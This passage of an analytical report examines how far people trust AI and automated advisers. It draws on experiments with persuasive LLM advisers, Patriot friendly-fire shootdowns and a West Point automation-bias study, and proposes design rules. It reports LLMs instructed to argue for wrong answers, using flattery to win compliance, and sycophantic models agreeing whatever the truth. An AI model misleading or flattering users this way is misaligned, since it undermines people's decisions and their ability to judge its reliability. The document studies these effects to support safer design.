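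Experiment 3 complicates that conclusion. Students who saw the always-right adviser's answers confirmed deferred to it more often than those who did not (67% against 38%), a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. This comparison was not preregistered, but it suggests that a good record can build trust when people have firm views and trust has room to rise. The feedback also showed students that they had been wrong about two questions they felt sure of, so they may have trusted themselves less as well as trusting the adviser more.

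People's opinion of an adviser can also change more than their behaviour. In Experiment 1, 61% of students accepted the always-wrong adviser's fifth answer, yet just afterwards they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that changes people's beliefs about an AI too little or not at all from feedback that changes their beliefs but not their reliance. Experiment 1 partly fits the second case, although students were unsure of their own answers to the fifth question and about 40% would have switched by chance.

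Even without feedback, students noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, an adviser that disagreed with them changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But students who had heard four false arguments were no more wary in the fifth conversation. They seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

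Feedback may also help by making people think harder. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that was right on some problems and wrong on others. Some participants received immediate feedback and a bonus for each correct answer. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this combination raised the share who rejected its wrong answers from 20% to 42%, and the share who accepted its right answers from 88% to 92%. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones ($d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2), not just more suspicious. Accuracy without AI help also rose, from 42% to 64%, which suggests greater effort. Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment, so it is unclear how much feedback contributed.

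People can learn to reinterpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used the confidence an AI reported to predict whether it was right. Their predictions improved even when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

### AI and human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 American adults recruited online. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the fifth conversation, when the adviser always disagreed, the rates work out at about 71% for the AI and 48% for the human.

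A good record also helped the AI more than it helped the human adviser. In the fifth conversation, an AI that was always right persuaded 90% of people, while one that was right half the time persuaded 55%. The rates for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

But the human advisers were other participants, with no special knowledge of the questions. They had to argue for an assigned answer, which was the opposite of their own on 48% of questions. Even when the assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Such explanations might have made an adviser look foolish even when feedback confirmed the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a doctor or an experienced officer.

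An AI has also outperformed people who were paid to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans steered quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. Quiz takers chose the answer they were steered towards 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with the paid humans. When that answer was wrong, the rates were 45.7% and 35.4%.

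Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, mainly when it argued for wrong answers, while the humans' influence stayed the same. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people who recognise an error sometimes trust the adviser less as a result. Unlike the students who talked to GPT-4.5, the quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they may have been more alert.

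### Flattery and fluency

In Experiment 3, conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint (42% against 17% overall). Rapport is one possible reason, but a conversation also contains arguments and replies to objections. In Experiment 2, where no feedback interfered, persuasion did not rise systematically from one conversation to the next, as it might have if rapport had been building. The AI's advantage over humans in Experiment 4 was also present from the first conversation.

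None of the four experiments varied rapport. In Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to build rapport whether its answers were right or wrong. They randomly assigned the adviser's record, the feedback, the use of hints and the type of adviser, with some reassignments of type when no human partner was available. Their evidence on flattery comes instead from labelling the tactics advisers happened to use in 3,563 conversations.

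Of those tactics, flattery had the strongest link with success. When an AI adviser complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning in its first message, the odds that the participant later accepted its answer were about 2.5 times as high (p = .003). That would raise a 60% chance of success to about 79%. The analysis adjusted for the length of the participant's opening message and any disagreement in it, but not for every cue in the message that the model could have responded to. A model may compliment people who already sound willing to change their minds, in which case flattery would predict success without causing it.

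Other friendly tactics did not show the same pattern. Asking about a participant's life or hobbies had no clear link with success after correction for multiple comparisons. Acknowledging the participant's point of view was associated with failure, perhaps because models did it more when people resisted. Flattery may help an adviser, but it isn't necessary, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

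People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best, though the difference was small. Advisers succeeded about four percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait. Students who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade.

The most important result for rapport is that people did not work out an adviser's reliability by themselves. If they can't see outcomes, they have to judge it from other signals, such as how often the adviser agrees with them. In Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, while the advisers' accuracy made no detectable difference. Agreement is a sensible guide if the person is usually right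 and the adviser judges independently, but a sycophantic model can agree whether or not the person is right. Jones and colleagues held agreement constant, so their experiments don't test one of the easiest ways for a bad adviser to keep someone's trust.

Fluency can also lead people to trust wrong advice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, a right answer had only a 54% chance of being rated higher than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than human persuaders did, and that these words were associated with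 greater compliance. Claude's messages were no more positive in tone than the humans', so cheerfulness does not explain its advantage.

The experiments on warm chatbots suggest that a warm tone can add to these effects. But fluent, confident argument is already so persuasive that an adviser might keep people's trust without being especially friendly.

### Which decisions provide feedback

Jones and colleagues compared immediate, authoritative feedback with no feedback. They note that feedback outside the laboratory can also arrive late or be hard to interpret because many things affect the outcome.

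Some medical decisions come close to the favourable case. An anaesthetist who follows a tool's advice on a drug to raise blood pressure can see the effect within minutes. A radiologist who accepts a tool's finding that a scan shows no cancer may learn of a missed tumour years later, or never. A suspicious scan often leads to a biopsy and a clear one usually doesn't, so radiologists would discover the tool's false alarms much sooner than its misses, and might trust its clear results too much. A patient who recovers after a treatment the tool recommended might have recovered anyway.

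Military tasks vary just as widely in whether and when people learn if advice was right. Soldiers who follow a robot's directions soon find out whether the route is blocked. A commander who picks one of several plans suggested by software never sees how the others would have turned out. If an air-defence officer holds fire and the aircraft flies away, the officer may never learn what it was. If the officer fires, an investigation may identify the aircraft, but too late to prevent a mistake.

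Professionals might do better than the students did. Across all four experiments, when people were 90% confident in their first answer, AI advisers were about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a wrong answer. The gap was only about one point when people were 50% confident. Someone with well-founded confidence may therefore be harder to mislead. Nobody in these experiments earned more by answering correctly, so higher stakes could also make people more careful.

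However, the conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average, and five of them are little evidence of how trust develops over months. A model instructed to defend a false answer also behaves differently from one that gives a false answer by mistake. Most importantly, an adviser that is always wrong is unusually easy to detect if people can see the correct answers. Real tools are mostly right, so their faults take much longer to notice. A user would need to learn the true outcomes of nearly 200 recommendations to establish that a tool is right 90% of the time rather than 95% (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level), and few air-defence officers will ever make that many real decisions to fire.

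## Air-defence crews and West Point cadets

Patriot, the US Army's main air- and missile-defence system, has no voice, face or personality. Its operators watch symbols on a radar display. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, partly because the crews trusted the system too readily. Patriot operators seldom get the feedback that helped students spot a bad adviser, since few of them ever fire at a real target. Their trust comes mostly from training, the system's reputation and doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight), all of which can distort trust even when a system has no friendly manner.

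### Two allied aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery's radar picked up a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the coded radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

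The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area.

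The crew's one check, for an IFF reply, added little independent evidence because a missing reply was among the criteria that had led the system to classify the track as a missile.

Waiting would have been a better check. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

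Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. They put the launchers on standby but left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how this safeguard failed about ten days later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

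Automation bias is a poor description of the F/A-18 shootdown, though people often apply it to both cases. The officer either did not know or did not remember what his order would make the machine do; he did not follow it against his own judgement. Doubting the radar track might have helped him, but less than knowing which mode the batteries were in would have.

### A good record and a bad guide

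Patriot's record in the war helps explain the crews' confidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and a probable ninth. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

But those two aircraft were among only 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate meant that a substantial share of targets were false. An operator who judged the system by how rarely it misclassified a friendly aircraft would have overestimated the chance that a reported "missile" was real.

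The record also differed by type of target. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles that US units engaged were real, but the only supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but the battery's success against a ballistic missile the previous day gave its crew little reason to trust the system when it classified a target as an anti-radiation missile. Lee and See would call this a problem of specificity, because the crews had learned to trust Patriot as a whole.

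### Crews who could say no

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. An operator who can refuse to fire offers little protection if they don't know when they should.

On this view, it matters less which mode the battery that hit the Tornado was using, because either way someone had a chance to stop the engagement and saw no reason to. Accounts of the mode differ. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the incidents. The British account, in which the crew launched the missile, fits the second version better.

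There is plenty of evidence that the training was poor. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not include these warnings. The Army also often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let operators' wider awareness of the airspace atrophy.

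Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. But his warning came 11 years before the shootdowns, which makes it better evidence than a theory fitted to them afterwards. He based it on research into how people work with automation and on his own experience with Patriot and older air-defence systems. Automatic mode also suited Patriot poorly. It came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, where ambiguous tracks were much more common. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War nevertheless encouraged the Army to rely on automatic mode.

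Better training may not be enough, however. Hawley points out that people are bad at watching a system for hours in case it fails, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. After 2003 the Army taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications and had them practise handling incidents like the shootdowns. But it did not lengthen training much, and as of 2017 similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

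### The Navy's more sceptical approach

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of a similar system, Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks, pick out threats and fire automatically unless a person intervenes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy left more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify each track on Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment could malfunction.

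Under the same manual, though, sailors were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. A Tornado with a failed IFF might not have been much safer near a Navy ship. Teaching people that a sensor is unreliable does little good if they must treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy in an emergency.

The Navy's approach also failed badly once. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, which means following one's own judgement over an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more reliable.

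It's not clear that the crew rejected anything. In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Ding describes two ways the display could have misled them. It did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out by comparing altitude readings. Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have got an accurate reading for the wrong aircraft, and more trust in Aegis would not have corrected that mistake.

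With so few disasters, and such different circumstances, the comparison can't show which service's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues don't claim that it does. They make three recommendations:

- Set and maintain qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, with requalification where the technology calls for it.
- Keep a system's design consistent across upgrades, and explain any departures to existing users.
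- Review the rules for using a system regularly, so that they match what it can do and what the organisation wants from it.

These recommendations come from case studies, not from trials comparing units that adopted them with units that did not. The F/A-18 shootdown supports the first and third recommendations quite directly, because commanders had just changed how crews used Patriot and an officer gave an order without allowing for the mode the system was in.

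### Training or software?

Ding thinks that explanations focused on the crews miss earlier problems in how the software was developed. The US military has usually bought software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements at the start, contractors build the system, and operators test it only near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this is why Patriot went to war with known faults in identifying friendly aircraft, and that even experienced operators had too little time and information to make up for them.

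The British inquiry gives this argument some support. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have kept the software from classifying the Tornado as a missile.

But the same inquiry suggests that a better-prepared crew could have made a difference. If they had held fire for longer, the system would probably have corrected itself. The missing codes and communications equipment were not software faults either. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the crew's training.

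Ding's cases also can't show how much the waterfall process raises the risk of accidents. He studies three accidents involving software developed this way and one successful operation that used software developed with constant feedback from users. Since the waterfall process was standard, it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident.

Hawley's and Ding's explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, and he also criticises the waterfall process. Better software would make Patriot right more often and give operators more to check, but a crew that accepts everything would still act on the remaining errors. Better training would help operators reject more of them.

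### Cadets and the public

The shootdowns show how training can produce overtrust. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, examines whether military education can reduce it. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The comparison group was the 702 of those adults who had attended university and were no older than 25.

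After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, while in the harder ones an identifying feature was sometimes completely hidden. They gave a first answer, usually received a one-line recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the message described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

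| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

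Neither group distinguished much between the algorithm and the analyst. Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public and were less than half as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables give overall figures of 14% and 23%, about twice those in its text, without explaining the difference. The rates also include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so they cannot be compared with the rates of 58% and 67% after disagreement in the drone-strike simulation.

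Lower general trust in AI does not explain why cadets resisted wrong advice more than the public did. On a trust index from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. Researchers who asked only about general trust would have missed the difference in how the two groups behaved.

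### Did training make the difference?

The experiment did not test whether training helps cadets evaluate AI better, because the researchers did not assign some cadets to a course on AI and others to none. Defense One, reporting the experiment in May 2026, nevertheless said in its headline that West Pointers "can be trained" to do so. Cadets scored 0.53 on an index of AI knowledge, compared with 0.27 for the public, but the groups also differed in nationality, sex, subject of study and probably motivation. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets three years later.

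Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference between cadets and the public. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for AI background, trust, practice accuracy, age and sex, and AI background itself had no significant effect on following wrong advice. But in the larger public sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, so a short introductory course could make some users more prone to it.

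Skill at the task may matter more than the adjusted results suggest. The public did hardly better than guessing in the practice rounds, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist an adviser. There were only five of these rounds, so adjusting for the practice score would remove only part of any difference in skill. Horowitz also told Defense One that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

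The paper reports that both groups were reluctant to follow correct AI advice, with "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of cases for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But the measure appears to count agreement with the AI as aversion, which makes it poor evidence that cadets undertrust AI. The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. The cadets' figure would therefore mean that they failed to switch in nearly 90% of the rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets usually identified aircraft correctly by themselves, so in most of those rounds they would already have agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

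### Soldiers who hold back

*Black Box Warfare* provides better evidence of reluctance. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's output reduced this aversion.

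Some of that reluctance may be good judgement. If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI must be right about 95% of the time for following its recommendations to break even. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, it must be right about 98% of the time. People who become more cautious as more civilians are at risk could therefore be responding correctly to the stakes, without underestimating the AI. Explanations that reduce this caution could lead them to accept more wrong recommendations.

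US officers also seem to combine interest with caution. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Lushenko's conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey that varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find which ones affect people's answers. Together with an earlier survey of cadets, the experiment suggests that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the services should use and oversee it. These surveys measure stated trust, and an officer who favours strict oversight on a questionnaire might still accept a bad recommendation when given only a minute to decide.

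Organisations can also go from trusting a system too much to trusting it too little. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but gave up ballistic missile defence, which Patriot had done well. A narrower rule could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles with confirmed tracks and required permission for everything else.

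### Would trained users resist a friendly machine?

None of these studies varied an adviser's manner, so they can't show whether military training protects people from praise, mimicry or warmth. They do suggest that it might when people can check the advice themselves. A cadet who can check the shape of a wing has grounds to reject wrong advice, however pleasantly it is given. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent check and about a minute to act, and any cue can more easily influence a decision made under those conditions.

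Time pressure can leave a decision to the organisation's chosen default without making people trust the machine more. Patriot's default was to fire, and the Air Force later changed it to holding fire. With an automatic system, a friendly manner could do harm by making an operator slower to intervene, even if it never persuaded anyone to approve a launch.

Cadets' responses to the adviser's description cast doubt on how far training protects them. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the message called the adviser extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate. Words alone can therefore change how much cadets rely on an adviser, though it is sensible to trust a tested system more, and in real service the description should be informative. A friendly manner might have less effect on them than a claim about testing, or it might make such a claim more convincing.

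To test whether friendliness makes an adviser more likely to mislead cadets, researchers could add friendly and neutral advisers to the aircraft task and randomly assign some cadets to practise catching the AI's errors first. If the neutral adviser misled cadets 8% of the time, about 260 independent decisions with each adviser would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the 5% significance level. Testing whether practice reduced the effect of friendliness would take considerably more decisions.

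## Design rules for matching trust to competence

No one has yet tested how much a friendly manner in an AI teammate misleads trained users, but designers still have to choose a manner. Six rules could help keep users' trust in line with the AI's competence. Some are supported by several experiments, and others by little more than a plausible argument.

### Rule 1: Leave out affiliative cues that do not serve the task

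Affiliative cues don't indicate whether advice is right, so whether they help depends on how reliable the agent is and how serious an error would be. Both change from task to task, but an agent's manner usually stays the same.

A warm tone made people accept more of a chatbot's wrong answers in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Copied head movements and a humanlike body had little or no effect on whether people followed advice. The rule is therefore less urgent for mimicry than for warm wording, but designers lose very little by leaving mimicry out.

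To decide which cues serve the task, designers can ask whether each behaviour would still be useful if it had no effect on the user's feelings. A robot that keeps in step while it helps carry a stretcher passes this test, as does a tool that waits for an operator to finish one query before starting another, but praise for the operator's judgement does not.

The main difficulty with the rule is that no manner is neutral. People trusted Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot less than the unmodified one, and users may ignore a cold agent even when it is right. A plain manner also doesn't prevent overtrust, since people usually deferred to even the plainest robot in the drone-strike simulation.

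### Rule 2: Let friendliness vary with the agent's confidence

An agent could instead sound warm and assured when it is probably right and more reserved when it is not. De Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014) proposed the underlying idea, trust-cue calibration, in *A Design Methodology for Trust Cue Calibration in Cognitive Agents*. It means giving operators cues that help them trust the system as much as it deserves. Their cues were mainly displays of risk and uncertainty, so applying the idea to friendliness extends their work.

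Making an agent warmer when it is more confident might help people rely on it when it is right. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time. It gives 70% of its advice warmly, and 90% of that advice is right. It gives the other 30% in a reserved tone, and about 57% of that advice is right. If warmth raises acceptance by ten percentage points and reserve lowers it by ten, acceptance of right advice rises by about six points and acceptance of wrong advice falls by three. But if the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, acceptance of both rises by four points, and the varying tone does no better than a slightly warmer constant one.

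The rule therefore depends on the agent stating lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested this in a trivia tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents. Users need the confidence cue when they disagree with the agent, but in the tournament's disagreements, using the agent's stated confidence to choose between the answers was barely better than chance. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ.

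There is also no direct evidence that varying an agent's friendliness improves people's decisions. *Un-trusting the Chat* (2025) describes a workshop in which design and AI experts suggested that chatbots adapt their language to their uncertainty, but the workshop did not test this. If an agent suddenly became less friendly, a user might also think it disapproved of something they had said. A number or a short phrase such as "low confidence" can convey the same information without these side effects, so this is the weakest of the six rules. It might be worth trying where developers have checked an agent's confidence against its accuracy in disagreements.

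### Rule 3: Show confidence and known failure conditions

An agent should show a separate reliability figure for each kind of case instead of a single average. An average hides the differences that users most need to know about, such as how much better the Patriot air-defense system identified some kinds of missile than others.

Failure conditions also have an advantage over confidence scores because developers can learn them from tests instead of relying on the model's own estimate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon system that picks out objects in drone and satellite imagery. Its training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it did poorly when analysts first used it to follow refugees in Ukraine. A notice that nobody had tested the system on European terrain would have warned them, whatever confidence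 the system reported.

When an agent explains its answer, a short statement of the evidence and the relevant limits is probably safer than a fluent defence. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in a question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features players trusted, such as quotations, did not predict whether an agent was right. Longer explanations can also raise users' confidence without improving their judgement.

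This rule takes testing time, since developers need enough cases of each type to estimate reliability separately. It also requires the user's attention, and people stop reading warnings that appear all the time. Because machine-learning systems often fail without warning on inputs unlike their training data, a list of known failures cannot be complete, but a user who has read a long one might assume that it is.

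### Rule 4: Return outcomes to users quickly

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback to recognise a bad adviser. The trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues offers some support from a more realistic setting. Players learned the correct answers as they played, and their error rate on questions they answered with AI help fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement.

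Players could also mute an unreliable agent to stop it answering for the team. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active. But even though the players were experts and got immediate feedback, 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment, often after an agent had already lost points for the team.

Many military decisions never produce a clear outcome, so units would have to create feedback in training. An air-defence crew could work through recorded tracks that investigators later identified, with the system's real classifications, including its mistakes, on the screen. Building a library of these tracks takes work, and secrecy may limit what it can contain.

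Fast feedback can also mislead users. A short run of successes can make them too trusting, and some kinds of error take much longer to discover than others. Users should therefore see a running record for each type of case, including outcomes that arrive late, not just whether the last recommendation worked.

### Rule 5: Have the person commit before seeing the advice

A person whose only job is to approve a machine's output tends to stop checking it. An opinion article in Military Times illustrates this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often, and its error messages were so poorly explained, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue without exercising judgement, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three of them died.

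Users who answer first can compare the advice with their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report in *To Trust or to Think* that "cognitive forcing", making people think about a problem before they accept advice on it, can reduce overreliance. In the trivia tournament, teams had to agree on an answer before they saw any AI suggestions, and they were misled less often (1.7%) than they missed good advice (3.9%). But all the teams worked this way, so we can't tell how much answering first affected these rates.

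Committing first is not enough if people doubt their own judgement. Participants in the drone-strike simulation committed first and still usually gave way. More confident people may instead cling to a wrong answer. In the tournament, when a team's answer was wrong and one of its two AI agents agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this. The risk is greater with a sycophantic agent, which might agree because it has seen the user's answer. The software should hide that answer from the agent until the agent has given its own.

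The rule also takes time, which an air-defence crew may not have. It suits target planning, intelligence analysis and medical diagnosis better than decisions a crew must make within a minute. Crews could still practise it in training, where instructors could also use it to see which AI recommendations each member accepts.

### Rule 6: Retest after any change of persona

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth made them less accurate in ways that standard tests mostly missed, although developers usually treat a change in tone as cosmetic.

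War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* describes a much more serious case in which a manufacturer treated a change as minor. Boeing moved the engines on the 737 Max, which changed how the aircraft flew, so it added software to make the aircraft handle like older 737s. This let Boeing present the aircraft as an update and avoid extensive retraining for pilots. When a faulty sensor gave the software false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. The parallel with a chatbot's tone is loose, because Boeing's software controlled the aircraft directly. Still, the case shows that a change presented as an update can receive less scrutiny than it needs.

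A developer who changes the wording of an agent's instructions every week could not afford a full retest with people each time. A cheaper first stage would have the old and new versions answer the same questions, including some from simulated users who are upset or hold false beliefs. If accuracy fell or raters noticed a change in tone, the developer would run the test with people. Military users should also get a persona that neither they nor the agent can adjust, since otherwise the version in service would gradually drift from the one that passed.

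### The case for rapport

Applying the first rule strictly could leave good systems unused. People often reject AI advice that would have corrected their mistakes, and some soldiers never try a useful robot at all. If a friendlier manner got more people to try a useful tool, the benefit could outweigh some overtrust, especially where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

Some of what people call rapport is coordination, which teams need. Partners who take turns, acknowledge requests and move predictably waste less time and get in each other's way less. These behaviors pass the usefulness test in Rule 1, so a designer can keep them without adding praise or mimicry.

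Users might also tell a friendly agent more, since people in human teams seem to share more information with partners who they think mean well. An officer who finds a tool approachable might tell it that a radar has been unreliable all morning, or admit to an earlier mistake. None of the experiments on friendly agents measured this, but it could be the best reason to make an agent friendly. It would also be a reason to measure what users tell an agent separately from what they accept from it.

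### Aiming for sufficient trust

Much research on trust between people and robots concerns repair, where a robot apologises, explains itself or promises to do better after a mistake. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes aiming instead for just enough trust for the current task, an amount that changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust, while a drone flying near civilians needs a lot. Webb and Hunt call this "trust satisficing", from an economists' term for choosing an option that is good enough.

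One method for matching trust to competence begins before a mission, when team members report how much they trust the robots, learn what the robots can and can't do, and agree when a person should take over. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people override a robot or how closely they move with it. If trust is too low for the next task, the team can try to raise it or give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust in the robot. If trust is too high, the robot can warn people about its limitations. After the mission, the team reviews whether these steps helped.

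After a robot fails, giving a person more control through closer supervision may be a better response than trying to repair trust with an apology, which does nothing to fix the fault. Webb and Hunt also cite a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials and explanations.

But sufficient trust is not the same as calibrated trust, because people can trust a robot enough to hand over a task it does badly. Letting a robot that is right 90% of the time act alone is worthwhile if a wrong action does twice as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does 20 times as much. In the second case, raising the team's trust would only make it easier to let the robot act alone when it shouldn't. The team should therefore decide how much the robot may do alone based on its reliability and the stakes, and then try to adjust people's trust to match.

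Measuring trust during a mission is also difficult. Webb and Hunt's main behavioural evidence comes from the small Bristol search experiment, which only weakly supported a link between trust and co-movement. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) found that lower trust went with more copying of words when 42 people shared out resources with an AI and a confederate. Software that treated all coordination as a sign of trust could therefore read low trust as high trust. Webb and Hunt suggest that moving in step might also help to rebuild trust, but this would conflict with Rule 1 unless the movement also helped with the task. Their framework is an outline that they have not tested as a whole.

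### An acceptance test for an agent's manner

A buyer who wants a friendly agent could require its developer to show that the manner does not make users accept many more mistakes. The test would work as follows:

1. Build a friendly and a neutral version of the agent that give the same advice in the same cases.
2. Script the advice so that each version is right 90% of the time in one block of cases and 60% in another.
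3. Randomly assign trained users to one version, and have each user work through both blocks without knowing which is which.
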